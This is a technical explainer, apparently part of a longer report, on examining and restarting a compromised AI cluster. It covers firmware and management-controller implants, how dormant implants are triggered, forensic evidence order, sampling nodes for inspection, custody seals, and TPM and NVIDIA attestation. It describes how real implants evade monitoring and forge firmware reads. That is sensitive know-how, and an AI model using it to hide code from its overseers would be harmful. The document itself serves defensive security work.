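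There appears to be no public record of a GPU implant in a real attack. To install one, an adversary would have to get code past the GPU's signature check or find a flaw in firmware that is already signed. A well-funded adversary who had the machine for months might plausibly attempt this, but an intruder who spent a few days on the management network is much less likely to.

The remedies for GPUs are also worse than those for other parts. An operator can reinstall the maker's firmware on a GPU, but the existing firmware normally takes part in the update and could fake it, as iLOBleed did. Replacing the GPU avoids this problem but is very expensive. In the 127-server installation, replacing the drives and network cards would cover 2,540 of the 4,064 devices counted earlier. The other 1,524 are the GPUs and their switch chips, which account for most of the machine's value.

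| Hiding place | Survives a reboot | Survives loss of power | Survives reinstalling the operating system | What removes it | Evidence from real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new system accepts them | Revoking them on every system | Fugaku; the US federal agency |
| Altered login software | Yes | Yes | Not if the source is clean | Reinstallation, followed by new passwords | Velvet Ant |
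| Shared boot image | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nodes install from it | A newly built image and a restart of every node | Possible reach at Fugaku; no altered image reported |
| Firewall memory, with a copy saved at shutdown | Yes | No, if the power goes suddenly | No, according to Cisco | Cutting the power, then reimaging | FIRESTARTER |
| Start-up firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reflashing with a separate programmer, or a new board | LoJax, on Windows PCs |
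| Management controller | Yes | Yes, if stored on its chip | Yes | Reflashing the whole chip, settings included, or a new board | iLOBleed |
| Drive firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replacement | Equation |
| Network card and accelerator firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replacement; reflashing if the device's update process is trustworthy | Apparently none for accelerators |

### What wakes a dormant implant

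Some implants run during routine events, which gives an examiner repeated chances to notice them. LoJax ran at every start, and the credential-recording modules in the Velvet Ant case ran whenever somebody logged in. A dormant implant may do nothing noticeable until its trigger arrives, so watching the restarted machine for a while may reveal very little.

The simplest trigger is a date. If the operators watch a restarted machine for 14 days, and the implant's date is equally likely to fall on any day of the coming year, the chance that it acts while they are watching is 14/365, or about 4%. They could catch a simple date check by setting the clock forward on an isolated server and watching for a response, but this would not trigger an implant that counts the hours it has been running or takes the time from an outside source. If the date passed during the shutdown, the implant may act as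 soon as the machine starts.

A login can also be a trigger, as with the secret password in Velvet Ant's modules. The login program behaved normally for anyone who didn't use that password.

The third kind of trigger is a workload. An implant in a driver or an accelerator could stay dormant until a job uses several hundred GPUs, or until a particular program starts. None of the real implants described above worked this way, but because one could, a clean result from a short test on one idle server can't replace a test under the machine's normal load. Hardware trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuitry) and backdoored models can have similar triggers.

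The best-documented trigger is a network message. The FIRESTARTER implant examined requests that anyone on the internet could send to the firewall's remote-access service. If a request contained the right marker, the implant ran the code that followed it. Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* calls such a message a "magic packet". Cisco Talos found that the implant passed all other requests to the firewall's normal software, so legitimate users noticed nothing.

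A defender can't find an implant of this kind by sending it guesses. CISA says the marker was an eight-character string unique to the installation, and the implant also checked a second eight-byte value specific to the victim. If each character of the string can be any of the 95 printable ones, there are 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take roughly 210,000 years, not counting the second value.

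### Why monitoring misses an implant that only listens

Network monitoring tends to catch backdoors in one of two ways. Many backdoors contact an outside computer at intervals to get instructions, and the monitor detects the repeated connections. Others open a network port, a numbered entrance for incoming traffic, and wait for the intruder to connect. A scan of the machine shows the extra port.

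An implant that only listens reads messages that were coming to the machine anyway, through a port that is supposed to be open. Until the right message arrives, the implant doesn't change the network's traffic. CISA says that FIRESTARTER produces no log events that standard monitoring tools could pick up, and that the main way to find it is to analyze a copy of the device's memory.

BPFdoor is an implant for Linux servers that several security companies have described since 2022. It uses a standard Linux feature that gives a program copies of arriving network packets before the server's own firewall rules discard any. The implant needs no open port of its own, and it can read the intruder's packet even if a rule on the server blocks it. A separate firewall in front of the server can stop the packet, unless someone has compromised that firewall too.

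Listening implants become visible once the intruder uses them. CISA began investigating at the federal agency after its monitoring picked up suspicious connections on the firewall. Monitoring can therefore limit how long an intruder stays active after returning, but weeks of quiet traffic aren't evidence that a machine is clean. Quiet traffic is even weaker support if the machine was isolated during those weeks, because the trigger couldn't have reached it.

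Isolation stops such an implant from acting as long as the isolation is complete, which for servers means isolating the BMC too. Moore notes that many boards let the BMC share the server's ordinary network socket, and that a command can switch it from the dedicated management socket to the shared one. BMCs may therefore still be reachable through the cables that carry the cluster's normal traffic, even after an operator has unplugged every management cable.

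## Preserving evidence and examining the machine while it is off

Isolating the cluster cuts a listening implant off from its trigger and is usually the first step in collecting evidence. The examiner then works through the evidence roughly in the order in which it would disappear.

1. Cut every connection between the cluster and outside networks, including any that reach the BMCs.
2. Copy the working memory of the servers that are still running.
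3. Copy the logs that other machines hold.
4. Disconnect all power.
5. Copy the drives.
6. Read the firmware chips.

The US standards institute NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* advises examiners to rank sources of evidence by how soon they will be lost, how much they are likely to reveal and how much effort they take to copy. Working memory comes before the drives because its contents are lost when the power goes off. Some logs are almost as urgent because new entries overwrite old ones. A second team can start on those logs while the first is still copying memory.

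### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

Switching off a compromised cluster stops the adversary from stealing models and spreading to more servers, but it also erases the working memory, which is the only place some implants exist. *So You Think You've Been Compromised*, a fact sheet from NCCIC, the US government's former centre for cyber incidents, therefore tells responders not to turn the system off. It also advises against disconnecting the network immediately, because the adversary may notice and remove the malware before anyone has copied it. A machine left connected may keep leaking data, so NCCIC leaves responders to weigh the two risks.

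It is generally better to disconnect an AI cluster from the network before copying its servers' memory. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move a 140 GB model out in 112 seconds. Copying one terabyte of a server's memory at a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, long enough for an adversary to take the model almost nine times.

Disconnecting the cluster from outside networks leaves the servers running, so the contents of their memory survive. An implant could still erase itself when it loses contact with its owner. Examiners can reduce this risk by preparing their copying tools before they cut the connection and starting with the servers most likely to hold an implant.

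CISA's *ED 25-03*, the September 2025 emergency directive on Cisco firewalls, required agencies to begin by copying the memory of their public-facing hardware and to submit the copies by the end of the following day. If a copy showed a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device immediately but not power it off. Copying memory first takes less time on a firewall than on an AI server, which has far more memory.

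FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, set different priorities after the FIRESTARTER firewall implant became public. It required cloud companies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of compromise and to unplug them within six days. It only recommended collecting logs, and it made submitting a copy of the memory optional. Because FIRESTARTER shows up mainly in memory, a company that skipped the copy could have unplugged an infected firewall and removed the implant without learning it had been there.

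That may be a sensible trade-off when the goal is to clean many companies' firewalls in a week. The owner of a supercomputer also needs to know whether an intruder got in, because the answer determines which other parts to examine. The exception is when an implant is actively doing damage, such as erasing the drives, which iLOBleed could do. Cutting the power immediately then saves more evidence than it destroys.

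### Copying memory from thousands of nodes

TechRadar reports that each of Fugaku's nodes has 32 GiB of usable memory, or more than five petabytes in total. Copying all of it at 50 gigabytes a second would take about 30 hours. An examiner would more likely copy the management servers first, then any node with signs of tampering, then a random selection of the others.

Running jobs overwrite memory, so it helps to pause nodes that are waiting to be examined. The jobs that kept running on Fugaku after the suspension may have overwritten any traces the intruder left in the nodes' memory.

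The copying tool normally runs on the suspect operating system, which an intruder may have altered to hide parts of memory from the tool. The copy can therefore provide strong evidence that an implant exists, but only weaker evidence that none does. The BMC and the GPUs have their own working memory, and manufacturers rarely give customers a tool for copying it. An implant that exists only there will probably disappear without a trace when the power is cut.

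NCCIC advises responders to run nothing on the suspect machine except the copying tools. Even an antivirus scan damages evidence, because it opens almost every file, changes the recorded times of last access and can push older entries out of the logs. The copy should go to an external drive, since writing it to the machine's own drive could overwrite deleted files that might still be recoverable.

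### Logs the adversary couldn't edit

A BMC's own records are poor evidence about that BMC. iLOBleed faked upgrades with all the right messages and log entries, as SecurityWeek reported, and also imitated the update screen, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*.

Logs on other machines are harder to falsify. Useful ones include login records that servers forwarded to a central log server, traffic records from firewalls and switches, door-badge records and power readings. The internet provider may also have traffic records. NIST notes that getting them typically takes a court order, so the operator should ask the provider early to keep them.

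Some operators respond to an intrusion by turning on more detailed logging. NIST warns that this can alter the evidence and alert the intruder, so the examiner should write down what changed and when.

### Cutting the power and copying the drives

Examiners have to choose between an ordinary shutdown and pulling the plugs. An ordinary shutdown runs commands that change the drives, and FIRESTARTER saved itself during that process. Pulling the plugs leaves the drives as they were, but it can damage files the server was writing.

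If nobody managed to copy an infected firewall's memory, an ordinary shutdown may still leave evidence on the disk. FIRESTARTER deletes its saved file only after the next start, so an examiner who removed the disk before then could find the implant on it. Choosing an ordinary shutdown for this reason depends on knowing how the implant behaves, because a different one might erase itself during the shutdown.

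The operator should find the recovery keys for any encrypted drives before the power is cut. The key in use disappears from memory at shutdown, and the security chip may not release it again if someone has changed the start-up firmware. Technicians can then disconnect every power supply, including spares, and confirm with a meter that the server draws no power.

To copy a drive, a technician connects it to another computer through a write blocker, a device that allows reads and blocks writes. The technician then hashes both the drive and the copy, and the hashes must match. From then on, investigators work only on copies. If the 1,270 drives in a 127-server installation held 4 TB each, reading them all at 2 GB a second per reader would take about 706 hours with one reader, or 35 hours with 20.

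The copy contains only what the drive's own firmware returns. Altered firmware could leave out a hidden area, and the firmware isn't in the copy. Solid-state drives also erase deleted data on their own whenever they have power, even behind a write blocker, so technicians should copy them soon after connecting them.

### Reading firmware with an external reader

A technician reads a firmware chip by attaching a reader to its pins while the server is unplugged. The reader powers the chip and copies every byte without running any code on the suspect server.

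The alternative is to read the chip with a program on the running server. In *Copernicus 2*, a presentation from the US research organisation MITRE, Kovah, Butterworth and colleagues described how altered start-up firmware can defeat such programs. Many server processors have a state called System Management Mode, in which they run code that the start-up firmware installed and the operating system can't inspect. When a program tries to read the chip, altered code in this mode can intercept the request and return clean bytes instead of the real ones.

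HITB's *SENTER Sandman* (2014), the summary of a conference talk, reports that the team's demonstration, Smite'em, could forge the results of every collection tool except the team's new one. The vulnerable tools included the team's own earlier tool and the widely used Flashrom and Chipsec. Smite'em was a laboratory demonstration, not something investigators found in an attack. The new tool counters it by using a feature of Intel processors to suspend System Management Mode during the reading. This fixes one weakness, but the reading still relies on the suspect server's processor.

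An external reader has limits too. Current can leak from the chip into neighbouring parts and garble the reading, so technicians read each chip at least twice and accept the copy only if the hashes match. Some components keep their firmware inside the main chip, where no reader can reach it, and others encrypt it. A malicious replacement chip could also return false contents, so finding one requires physical inspection. External reading works best for the start-up firmware and the BMC.

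### Comparing the copy with a reference value

The chip holds settings as well as code, so the examiner uses the layout in the manufacturer's update file to divide the copy into regions. The examiner then compares the program code byte for byte. The other regions need individual checks.

| What differs | Usual innocent cause | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and network addresses | The factory gives each board its own | They don't match the inventory, or another board has the same ones |
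| Settings | An administrator's choices | Nobody approved them, or they switch off secure boot |
| Logs and error records | Normal operation | The region contains program code |
| Saved hardware measurements | The server stores them to start faster | They extend beyond the space the manufacturer set aside |
| Program code | A different version | It matches no genuine version |
| Unused space | None; it normally holds one repeated value | It contains anything else |

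An examiner should be able to account for every difference, including those in regions that are expected to vary, because the tampered settings backup in Moore's research had its file hidden in such a region. The explanation may be as simple as an administrator having changed the start-up order in March.

### When the manufacturer publishes no reference value

The best substitute is a copy that the owner made when the machine arrived, provided the adversary could never reach it. Few owners have such a copy. The others can extract the code from the manufacturer's signed update file, although this file often omits regions that only the factory writes. They can also ask the manufacturer to share hashes confidentially, or buy a new board through a separate supplier and read its chip.

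Security companies sometimes compile their own lists of known-good firmware versions. Padvish's *What is iLO?* describes an open-source tool that copies the firmware of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's BMC and checks it against such a list. The check's reliability depends on how complete the list is and how the tool obtains its copy. If the suspect BMC supplies the copy, the copy may be false.

An up-to-date version number cannot replace a reference value. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit*, a 2022 discussion on the manufacturer's customer forum, an employee of the firm that discovered the rootkit wrote that the firm had seen the attacks affect fully patched servers.

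### Comparing identical nodes

When a reference value is missing, technicians can also compare a cluster's identical servers with each other. Suppose they read the start-up chips of 127 such servers and compute a hash of the code region on each. If 126 hashes agree and one differs, the odd server needs a closer look, even though nobody knows the correct hash.

The comparison sorts the servers into groups with identical code, but it doesn't show which groups are compromised. If an adversary altered 120 servers while seven were away for repair, the seven clean ones would stand out. The examiner still has to verify one member of each group, but that might mean finding reference values for two or three chips instead of 127.

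This method fails if every node carries the same alteration, because the 127 hashes would then match. An adversary who controlled the management servers could have sent the same altered firmware to every node, or a supplier could have altered it before delivery. Comparing the nodes with a spare board stored unused since before the intrusion would reveal changes made through the management servers, but not those made by the supplier.

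Manufacturers also revise boards during production, so uncompromised servers bought in two batches may form two groups. The examiner can usually explain such a split from purchase records, and should otherwise treat both groups as suspect.

### How many nodes to examine

Reading a chip on every node of a large cluster may take too long, so examiners often choose nodes at random. Suppose that a share *p* of the nodes carries an implant, and that one examination of an altered node finds the implant with probability *s*. A randomly chosen node then gives a finding with probability *sp*, and gives none with probability 1 − *sp*. The chance that *n* examinations all find nothing is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one finding is:

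1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ

If 1% of the nodes are altered and the examination detects every altered node it is used on, examining 299 nodes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered node. If the examination detects only 80% of altered nodes, 373 nodes must be examined for the same chance. The table gives the number needed for a 95% chance in other cases.

| Share of nodes altered | Examination catches all | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
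|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

At 15 minutes a node, 299 examinations take about 75 hours. The size of the cluster hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 would be enough for 30,000 nodes or for all of Fugaku.

If all 299 sampled nodes are clean, the examiner can say that an alteration of 1% or more of the cluster would probably have shown up. On Fugaku, 1% is about 1,590 nodes, so the sample gives little assurance against an adversary who altered only 50. A clean sample also does not mean that the machine has a 95% chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how likely an intrusion was to begin with.

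The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the cluster, so it doesn't hold when only one node carries an implant. If one node in a cluster of 10,000 has been altered, 9,500 nodes have to be examined for a 95% chance of finding it, even if the examination never misses an implant. At 15 minutes per node, that would take more than a year of forty-hour weeks. If the examination misses one implant in five, examining all 10,000 nodes gives only an 80% chance. A second, independent examination of every node would raise that to 96%, but repeating the same method wouldn't help if it can't detect that kind of implant.

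Sampling also saves little work in a small cluster when only one server has been altered. Even if an examination always detects an altered server, investigators must examine 121 of 127 servers, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 13 servers have been altered, examining 25 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An adversary who knows this would put an implant on as few machines as possible and choose machines that control the others. The examiner should therefore read the chips of every management server and every server with signs of tampering, and sample the ordinary nodes at random. The examiner should keep the choice of nodes secret until the examination begins, because an adversary with someone inside the building could clean or swap the selected ones.

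### Custody during the shutdown

These results describe the machine on the day of the examination. If it then stands unused for six months, the owner has to show that nobody altered it during that time.

The first step is to inventory every part, including those that seem clean, by photographing it and recording its serial number, position, firmware version and firmware hash. Comparing this inventory with a second one made before the restart will reveal most substitutions. CISA's directive on Cisco firewalls similarly required each agency to list every product within the directive's scope, whatever the memory analysis had found. An attacker can move a serial-number label to a substitute board, so investigators also need to check the number stored in the chip.

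For evidence that may be used in court, NIST recommends recording who had physical custody of each item, what they did with it and when. It suggests making one person responsible for photographing, labelling and documenting everything. The record is also useful without a court case, because the person who approves the restart may never have met the people who examined the machine.

Tamper-evident seals are numbered labels, tapes or locks that show damage when someone opens them. Technicians put them on server cases, rack doors, unused ports and disconnected power sockets, and keep photographs of the seals and a list of their numbers elsewhere. A broken seal shows that someone gained access but not what they did. An intact seal is weaker evidence, because a skilled adversary may be able to open it without visible damage or replace it with a copy.

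Cameras help to explain a broken seal if the recordings go to a system that the machine's administrators can't edit. They show who stood at a rack, but a person's back can hide their hands. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, bans cameras and microphones from the most sensitive rooms as "collaborative computing devices". Fixed security cameras may fall outside that rule, but an operator following the draft might prefer to film the entrances. The draft also calls for two people to be present whenever anyone has unescorted access to those rooms, and for critical hardware to be inspected before first use and periodically afterwards.

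A power meter can show that a machine wasn't running. A server on standby that draws 20 watts for its BMC uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, while an unplugged one uses none, so a meter on each rack can easily distinguish them. A meter for the whole building is much less useful. If 127 servers in an occupied part of the building use 10 kilowatts each, a 1% error in the reading is 12.7 kilowatts, enough to hide one server at full load.

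A zero reading on the meter is evidence that nobody used the machine, but somebody could still have altered it, because a portable reader like the examiner's can also write to a chip while the server is unplugged. The evidence against alteration comes from the seals, cameras and second inventory.

### What proposals for verifying AI agreements add

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face a similar problem on a larger scale, because each would want proof of what the others' machines were doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose connecting recording devices to the network links between AI chips, and using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors would compare that estimate with the work the owner had declared.

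Power and traffic measurements are easier to interpret when a cluster is shut down. It is hard to tell from power readings whether a busy cluster ran only its declared jobs, but a cluster that is supposed to be off should use no power and carry no traffic. These measurements could therefore give good evidence that nobody secretly trained a model on a machine in storage.

They are much less suited to showing that the hardware is unaltered. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, whereas rewriting a 32 MB firmware chip takes a few minutes on one board. They write that engineers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures, and they expect that states could get round the technical measures until research advances. They consider staff interviews and whistleblower protection closer to ready. Both could help with a stored machine, because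 a guard or technician may know about a visit that the cameras did not record.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that holds a secret signing key. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key. After a shutdown, the owner could send the processor a random number to sign. A valid signature would show that the key had survived, so the enclosure had probably stayed closed.

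The circuit would have to work while the server was unplugged, so it would presumably need a battery that lasts as long as the shutdown. The enclosure would protect the AI chip and its memory but not the BMC or start-up firmware elsewhere on the board. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems are unsolved and that early versions may have to accept weaker security.

The design could also require the second processor to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if an update is missed. After a shutdown longer than that interval, the machine would need new firmware before it could compute anything, so the owner would have to trust the source of the update as well as the enclosure.

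## How attestation checks what a machine has started

Attestation can show which code a server loads when it starts, whereas reading a chip while the server is unplugged shows only what the chip contains. As a component starts, security hardware records hashes of the code the component loads and signs a report of them. An outside computer, called the verifier, compares the report with reference values. Attestation also covers parts that an external chip reader can't reach, such as a GPU that keeps its firmware inside the main chip.

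### Blocking code and recording it

Secure boot refuses to run code without a valid signature, while measured boot records the code's hash and then runs it regardless. Secure boot works even if nobody is watching the machine, but an old, flawed version of the firmware can still get past it if the signature is valid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a remedy called rollback protection, in which the device keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing a chip's voltage as it checks the signature. The owner of a seized machine therefore can't rely on secure boot alone.

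Measured boot would let the old version run but would record its hash, so the verifier could reject the machine. A server can use both methods at once.

### The recording rule

Many servers keep the record in a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM has a set of registers, each of which holds one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers used for start-up. It can only give the TPM the hash of the next piece of code, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

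new value = hash(old value joined to hash of next code)

These registers return to their starting value only when the server resets.

In a toy version with two-digit numbers, the machine writes the register's old value and the next code's hash side by side, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new value. If the register holds 41 and the next hash is 68, the joined number is 4168 and the new value is 94. The table shows a four-stage start-up that begins with the register at 00, first with clean code and then with an altered bootloader whose hash is 23 instead of 68.

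| Stage | Hash, clean | Register, clean | Hash, bootloader altered | Register, bootloader altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Bootloader | 68 | 94 | 23 | 49 |
| Operating-system core | 15 | 06 | 15 | 65 |
| Drivers | 82 | 03 | 82 | 83 |

The last two stages are identical in both cases, but the register ends at 83 instead of 03. The altered bootloader couldn't prevent this, because the clean start-up firmware had recorded the bootloader's hash before running it.

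Once running, the altered bootloader can load an altered operating system and record the clean hash, 15, for it. The entries after the first altered stage are therefore unreliable, but the bootloader still has to get the register back to 03. In the toy version it could do this by recording 02 for the drivers, since 6502 also leaves a remainder of 3. With a real hash such as SHA-384, nobody knows a better method than guessing, which would take about 10¹¹⁵ attempts.

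The final value doesn't identify the stage that changed, so the server also keeps an ordinary list of the hashes. The verifier repeats the calculation using the list. The entries 41, 23, 15 and 82 give 83, which matches the register, and the list shows that the bootloader changed. If an adversary changed the 23 in the list to 68, the calculation would give 03, which doesn't match the register.

The rule does not protect the machine if the first code to run has been altered and measures itself, because that code can record 41 as its own measurement. The first measurement has to come from the root of trust, which may be code fixed in the silicon or a separate chip that reads the firmware before the processor runs it.

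### The exchange with a verifier

The verifier should be a computer that the adversary never controlled. A typical exchange has five steps.

1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the report must include. This prevents a compromised server from replaying a report that it saved before the compromise.
2. The security chip signs the nonce and the recorded hashes with a private key that stays inside the chip. Software that handles the report afterwards, including the operating system, can't change it without invalidating the signature.
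3. The verifier checks the certificate chain, a series of signed statements that connects the chip's key to its manufacturer. This prevents a program with a key of its own from posing as a genuine chip. The verifier also asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from a signed list. This catches a genuine chip that has loaded altered or outdated code.
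5. The verifier accepts or rejects the server, and another system acts on the result. Otherwise a server that failed could join the cluster anyway.

A key server can carry out the last step by withholding the keys that decrypt the disks or models. For example, NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* has operators register the hash of the operating-system image before the key server releases production keys.

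The first step works only if the verifier chooses the nonce. In NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switch trays in GB200 racks, the nonce is optional in one of the commands for requesting a report. If the operator omits it, the tray's management controller (BMC) generates one. A compromised BMC could then return an old report along with its original nonce.

Stolen signing keys can defeat the third step, and certificates that expired during a long shutdown can make an honest machine fail it.

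### One report for each component

A TPM records what the main processors load, but it doesn't measure the firmware inside every network card or GPU. Those parts need their own roots of trust and have to sign their own reports.

In NVIDIA's switch tray, separate security chips report on the BMC, the start-up firmware, a programmable logic chip and two NVLink switch chips. Each security chip measures both copies of its component's firmware, as well as its own firmware. The report can therefore reveal an implant in the spare copy, which might otherwise remain there until a fault made the component switch to that copy. The tray's TPM covers the bootloaders and some of the start-up settings.

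The security chips send their reports to the BMC using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF. SPDM defines the messages for requesting a device's certificates and signed measurements, so one BMC can collect them from parts by different makers. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes accelerator cards that respond to the same kind of request.

The verifier gets all these reports through the BMC, which may itself be compromised. The BMC can't forge a report, because it doesn't have the security chips' keys, but it can withhold one, so the examiner should treat a missing report as a failure. The TPM's report comes through the tray's operating system instead.

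Small devices often use another standard, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which makes the signing key depend on the code. The device holds a permanent secret. At start-up, fixed code combines this secret with the hash of the first firmware to produce a new secret, then blocks access to the permanent one until the next reset. The first firmware does the same for the code that follows. The signing key comes from the last secret, so altered firmware gets a different key from clean firmware.

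NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes how a network card attests to what it has started, using a chain of six certificates. The first three are part of the firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into protected memory. The card creates the last two at every start. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs its reports with the sixth certificate's key.

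| Part | What signs the report | What the report covers | Reference values from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC and start-up firmware (switch tray) | A separate security chip for each | Both stored copies of the firmware | Yes |
| Bootloaders and start-up settings (switch tray) | TPM | Hashes recorded during start-up | Only for some registers |
| GPU | A processor inside the GPU | The GPU's firmware and measurements tied to the driver version | Yes |
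| Network card (ConnectX-7, -8 and -9, BlueField-3) | A root of trust inside the card | Hardware configuration and firmware | Yes |

The entry for bootloaders is the weakest. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists registers 0 to 7 but gives reference values only for register 0, which covers the core start-up firmware, and register 7, which covers the secure boot policy. The altered bootloader in the worked example would change register 4, which has no reference value. NVIDIA's guide *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any security-chip measurement that has no reference value, and a verifier that treated TPM measurements the same way would miss the change.

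Register 7 would probably show that someone had switched off secure boot, but it might not show an older bootloader that has a known flaw and is signed by the usual signer. To detect such a bootloader, the owner can start one server from a newly built, trusted image, record its register 4 value and compare identical servers against it.

### Checking the GPUs

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer on NVIDIA's forum described how a request reaches a GPU. The driver on the server receives the verifier's nonce and passes it to a small processor inside the GPU, which signs the measurements. Like the BMC, a compromised driver can only block or delay the report.

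According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier uses two signed lists of reference values, one for the firmware stored on the card and one for the driver version. It checks both lists' signatures and certificates, and confirms that the lists' version numbers match the GPU's. When it checks whether a certificate has been revoked, it sends another nonce so that nobody can replay a response from before the revocation.

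The results also show whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled. Examiners should check both entries as well as the overall result, because debugging functions can give engineers or an intruder access that a GPU normally blocks.

The forum developer asked what the driver measurements cover. The GPU produces them, so they presumably describe the code that the driver loads into the GPU, not the much larger part of the driver that runs on the server's processors. An examiner would need to check that part along with the rest of the operating system.

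NVIDIA runs a cloud service that checks GPU reports and returns a signed result. If operators have isolated a cluster for a restart, it can't contact this service directly. The operators can run the verification software on a separate computer or use that computer to forward the reports, since forwarding doesn't affect the signatures. That computer still needs current reference values and certificate revocation status from NVIDIA.

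The service has supported the H100 since July 2023, and it gives a separate result for each GPU and switch chip as well as an overall one. NVIDIA's monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, checks GPUs across many servers, but Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* lists attestation only for two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. So the owner of the 127 DGX H100 servers would have to use the service or the verification software directly.

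In that installation, the GPUs, switch chips and network cards come to 22 devices per server, or 2,794 in total. The examiner should compare the device identities in the reports with the inventory, because an overall pass covers only the devices whose reports reached the verifier.

Some uncompromised devices will probably fail attestation too. If each of the 2,794 had a 0.1% chance of failing for an innocent reason, there would be about three such failures on average, and a 6% chance of none. One possible reason is an incomplete update. NVIDIA publishes its reference values for the switch tray's BMC and programmable logic chip as a pair, so updating only one can cause a mismatch. Operators need a rule for investigating failures before the restart, or they may get used to ignoring them.

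Methods for attesting a whole rack are still being developed. The June 2026 programme of a conference on protecting data while computers process it included an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switch chips as one system (CC Summit, 2026).

### Parts that cannot report

NVIDIA's list for the switch tray contains no power supplies or fans, so a power supply with rewritable firmware would need another kind of check, or replacement. Whether a drive can sign a report depends on the model, and the owner has to ask each maker. If no drives can, attestation does not cover 1,270 of the 4,064 devices in the 127-server installation.

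Older network cards may also be unable to report what they have started. NVIDIA's guide *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists reference values for ConnectX-7 and later models and for BlueField-3. A BlueField card also has its own management controller with a separate security chip, so the examiner needs two reports from each card.

Even when a component sends a report, the report may not cover everything stored on it. The BMC's report covers its firmware image, but probably not a file hidden in its settings, like the one Moore's team demonstrated. None of these reports covers the model files on shared storage.

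### Open designs for the root of trust

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company both vouches for its network devices and supplies their reference values. This is convenient for customers, but it could let a compromised or dishonest supplier make altered firmware pass attestation. Customers also can't inspect a proprietary root of trust for mistakes.

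Two open projects try to make that part easier to inspect. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a block of circuitry and firmware that designers can build into a processor, GPU or network chip. It measures the chip's first firmware and derives its keys using DICE. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, began as a design for a complete security chip that can be mounted beside other components on a board. The non-profit lowRISC manages the project.

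Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem for checks built into AI chips, and call for thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot. They also list the problem of confirming that a manufactured chip matches the published design, which openness doesn't solve. Neither an open design nor a way to confirm the match helps with a machine whose chips were made without it.

### Protecting, detecting and recovering

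Attestation depends on firmware that resists tampering. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) set out three duties for the makers of computers and components. The firmware maker AMI notes in *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* that the guidelines cover BMCs, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs as well as the main start-up firmware.

| Duty | What the device must do | Limit for an owner restarting a machine |
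|---|---|---|
| Protect | Accept only authentic firmware updates and block other changes | Someone with a programmer can write to some chips directly |
| Detect | Find unauthorised changes before the code runs | A validly signed implant looks authorised |
| Recover | Restore firmware and important settings to a sound state | The stored recovery copy must itself be sound |

AMI explains that a computer counts as "protected" if its critical devices meet the first duty, "recoverable" if they meet the other two, and "resilient" if they meet all three. If the adversary had physical access, a computer that is only protected might start from a chip they rewrote while the computer was unplugged, because it isn't required to check the firmware again before running it.

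Recovery can also destroy evidence. If a server detects altered firmware when the power returns and automatically replaces it, the owner gets a clean server but loses the implant, which is the best clue to which other servers to examine. Technicians should therefore read the contents of the firmware chips before turning the servers back on.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further for accelerators that handle the most valuable models, and assumes that the server around them may be compromised. This assumption is also sensible when restarting a suspect machine.

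Under the draft, each accelerator has an identity key from the factory and stores its keys where the server can't read them. The accelerator accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an intruder has full control of the server. The signature requirement also covers all other code that runs on the accelerator, including the programs that do the AI calculations. Each accelerator proves its state to a remote verifier without relying on the server, and accelerators authenticate one another before exchanging data. Operators have to keep verifying these proofs during use and record the results in a log that exposes tampering.

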